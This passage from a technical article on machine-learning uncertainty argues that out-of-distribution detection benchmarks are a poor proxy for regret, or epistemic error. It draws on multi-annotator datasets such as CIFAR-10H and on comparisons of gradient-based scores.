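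An input can be OOD and have almost no regret. A network trained on handwritten digits might receive three images. The first is a typed 7, which comes from a different source, and the network gives 7 a probability of 0.98. The second is a handwritten digit that 90% of people read as a 4 and 10% as a 9, but the network gives 4 a probability of 0.2 and 9 a probability of 0.8. The third is a handwritten scrawl that half of people read as a 1 and half as a 7, and the network gives each a probability of 0.5.

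| Image | Source | Expected loss | Unavoidable loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed 7 | OOD | 0.02 nats | 0 | 0.02 nats |
| Handwritten 4, read as a 9 | familiar | 1.47 nats | 0.33 nats | 1.15 nats |
| Scrawl, 1 or 7 | familiar | 0.69 nats | 0.69 nats | 0 |

No single score can perfectly detect OOD inputs, predict losses and measure regret, because each task requires a different ranking of these images. A perfect OOD detector flags only the typed 7, which the network classifies correctly, and accepts the 4, which the network misclassifies. A perfect predictor of losses ranks the 4 highest, then the scrawl, then the typed 7. A perfect measure of regret also ranks the 4 highest but ranks the scrawl lowest.

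The example depends on counting the typed 7 as OOD even though it belongs to a known class. In OpenOOD's standard test, OOD images show classes the network has no label for, so it can't classify them correctly. The full-spectrum version would count the typed 7 as in-distribution. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from researchers defining OOD differently.

Paplhám and colleagues derive the best possible score for each task. For OOD detection, it is the ratio of the OOD density to the in-distribution density, the same ideal that Begon and Geurts described. Regret depends on the labels, the loss and the network's predictions, none of which affect this ratio. In a regression example where they knew every quantity exactly, the OOD score was high in a region with little training data, while regret was high where the prediction was wrong.

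### How well the tests agree

Regret is hard to measure because most datasets give only one label per image, which isn't enough to estimate the true probabilities. Paplhám and colleagues used datasets in which several people labelled each image, and treated the share of people who chose each label as its true probability. One of these, CIFAR-10H, has about 50 labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They also used eight smaller collections called DCIC, which cover subjects such as plankton and tree species, and APPA-REAL, in which people guess the ages of faces.

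The test accepts the inputs with the lowest uncertainty and records their average regret, then repeats this for every possible share of accepted inputs. It averages the results and rescales them so that a perfect ordering gets 0 and a random one gets 1. Paplhám and colleagues applied it to 14 methods, including deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and a last-layer Laplace approximation. The table shows how closely the test's ranking of the methods matched their ranking on other tasks, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation. For DCIC, it gives the median over the five datasets with stable rankings.

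| Other ranking | CIFAR-10H | DCIC | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret again, with a different random seed | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| OOD detection, near | 0.18 | 0.21 (all OOD sets) | 0.64 |
| OOD detection, far | 0.04 | – | 0.47 |
| Choosing images to label | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Rejecting predictions with a high loss | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

Performance on OOD detection correlated poorly with performance on regret on CIFAR-10H and DCIC, and moderately on APPA-REAL. The individual correlations are imprecise because they cover only 14 methods, so a correlation of 0.18 is statistically compatible with values from about −0.4 to 0.65. On CIFAR-10H, the correlation rose to between 0.22 and 0.53 when Paplhám and colleagues used other losses. But the results of the regret test were much more repeatable than these correlations, so noise alone doesn't explain the disagreement. A method's rank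 on an OOD benchmark is a poor substitute for its rank on regret.

Labels from several people are also an imperfect reference. People may disagree about a tiny, blurred photograph of a cat even though the animal was certainly a cat. Regret is also broader than epistemic uncertainty as defined here because, as Paplhám and colleagues point out, it includes errors caused by the choice of architecture or by imperfect training, which more data might not remove.

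Someone who uses OOD detection to test epistemic uncertainty could object that the regret test covers only familiar images, since regret isn't defined for an image whose class isn't among the network's possible answers. A high uncertainty score can also be reasonable when the actual regret is low. The network classified the typed 7 correctly, but if it had never processed typed digits, other networks that fit the training data equally well might have got it wrong. The expected regret would then be high, and the correct answer would be partly luck. This argument supports high uncertainty on some OOD inputs, but the AUROC still doesn't measure how accurate the uncertainty is.

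### What the regret results imply for gradient scores

Ranking the images by regret gave almost the same order as ranking them by loss on most datasets, with a correlation of 0.99 on CIFAR-10H, so detecting high regret was close to the task of rejecting high-loss predictions. REGrad barely beat plain entropy on the rAULC, which measures a similar ability, so its advantage at OOD detection may not carry over to regret.

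The two tasks don't always produce similar rankings. When Paplhám and colleagues trained networks on the full distribution of people's labels instead of single labels, the networks learned which images were ambiguous, and regret made up less of their loss. The correlation between the two rankings then fell to 0.25 on one collection of tree photographs. Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty could be valuable on these photographs, but current methods gained little from it. Combining a method's two estimates typically brought it only 9% closer to the best possible result than using the better one alone.

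The findings also weaken the case for using active learning to judge estimates of epistemic uncertainty, a test in which REGrad had a small lead. On DCIC, choosing the images with the highest true regret was no better than choosing at random, and often worse. On APPA-REAL, this beat random choice, but scores such as entropy generally did better. The value of a label depends on how much it improves predictions for other images. An image unlike any other may have high regret, but labeling it may do little to improve those predictions.

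The regret test would be easy to apply to gradient scores because it needs only an ordering of the inputs, so the unknown scale of a gradient norm doesn't matter. One could compute REGrad, GradNorm and entropy for a single CIFAR-10 network and compare how well each orders the 10,000 images of CIFAR-10H by regret. Including each gradient score's output factor as a separate score in the comparison would show whether the gradients add anything.
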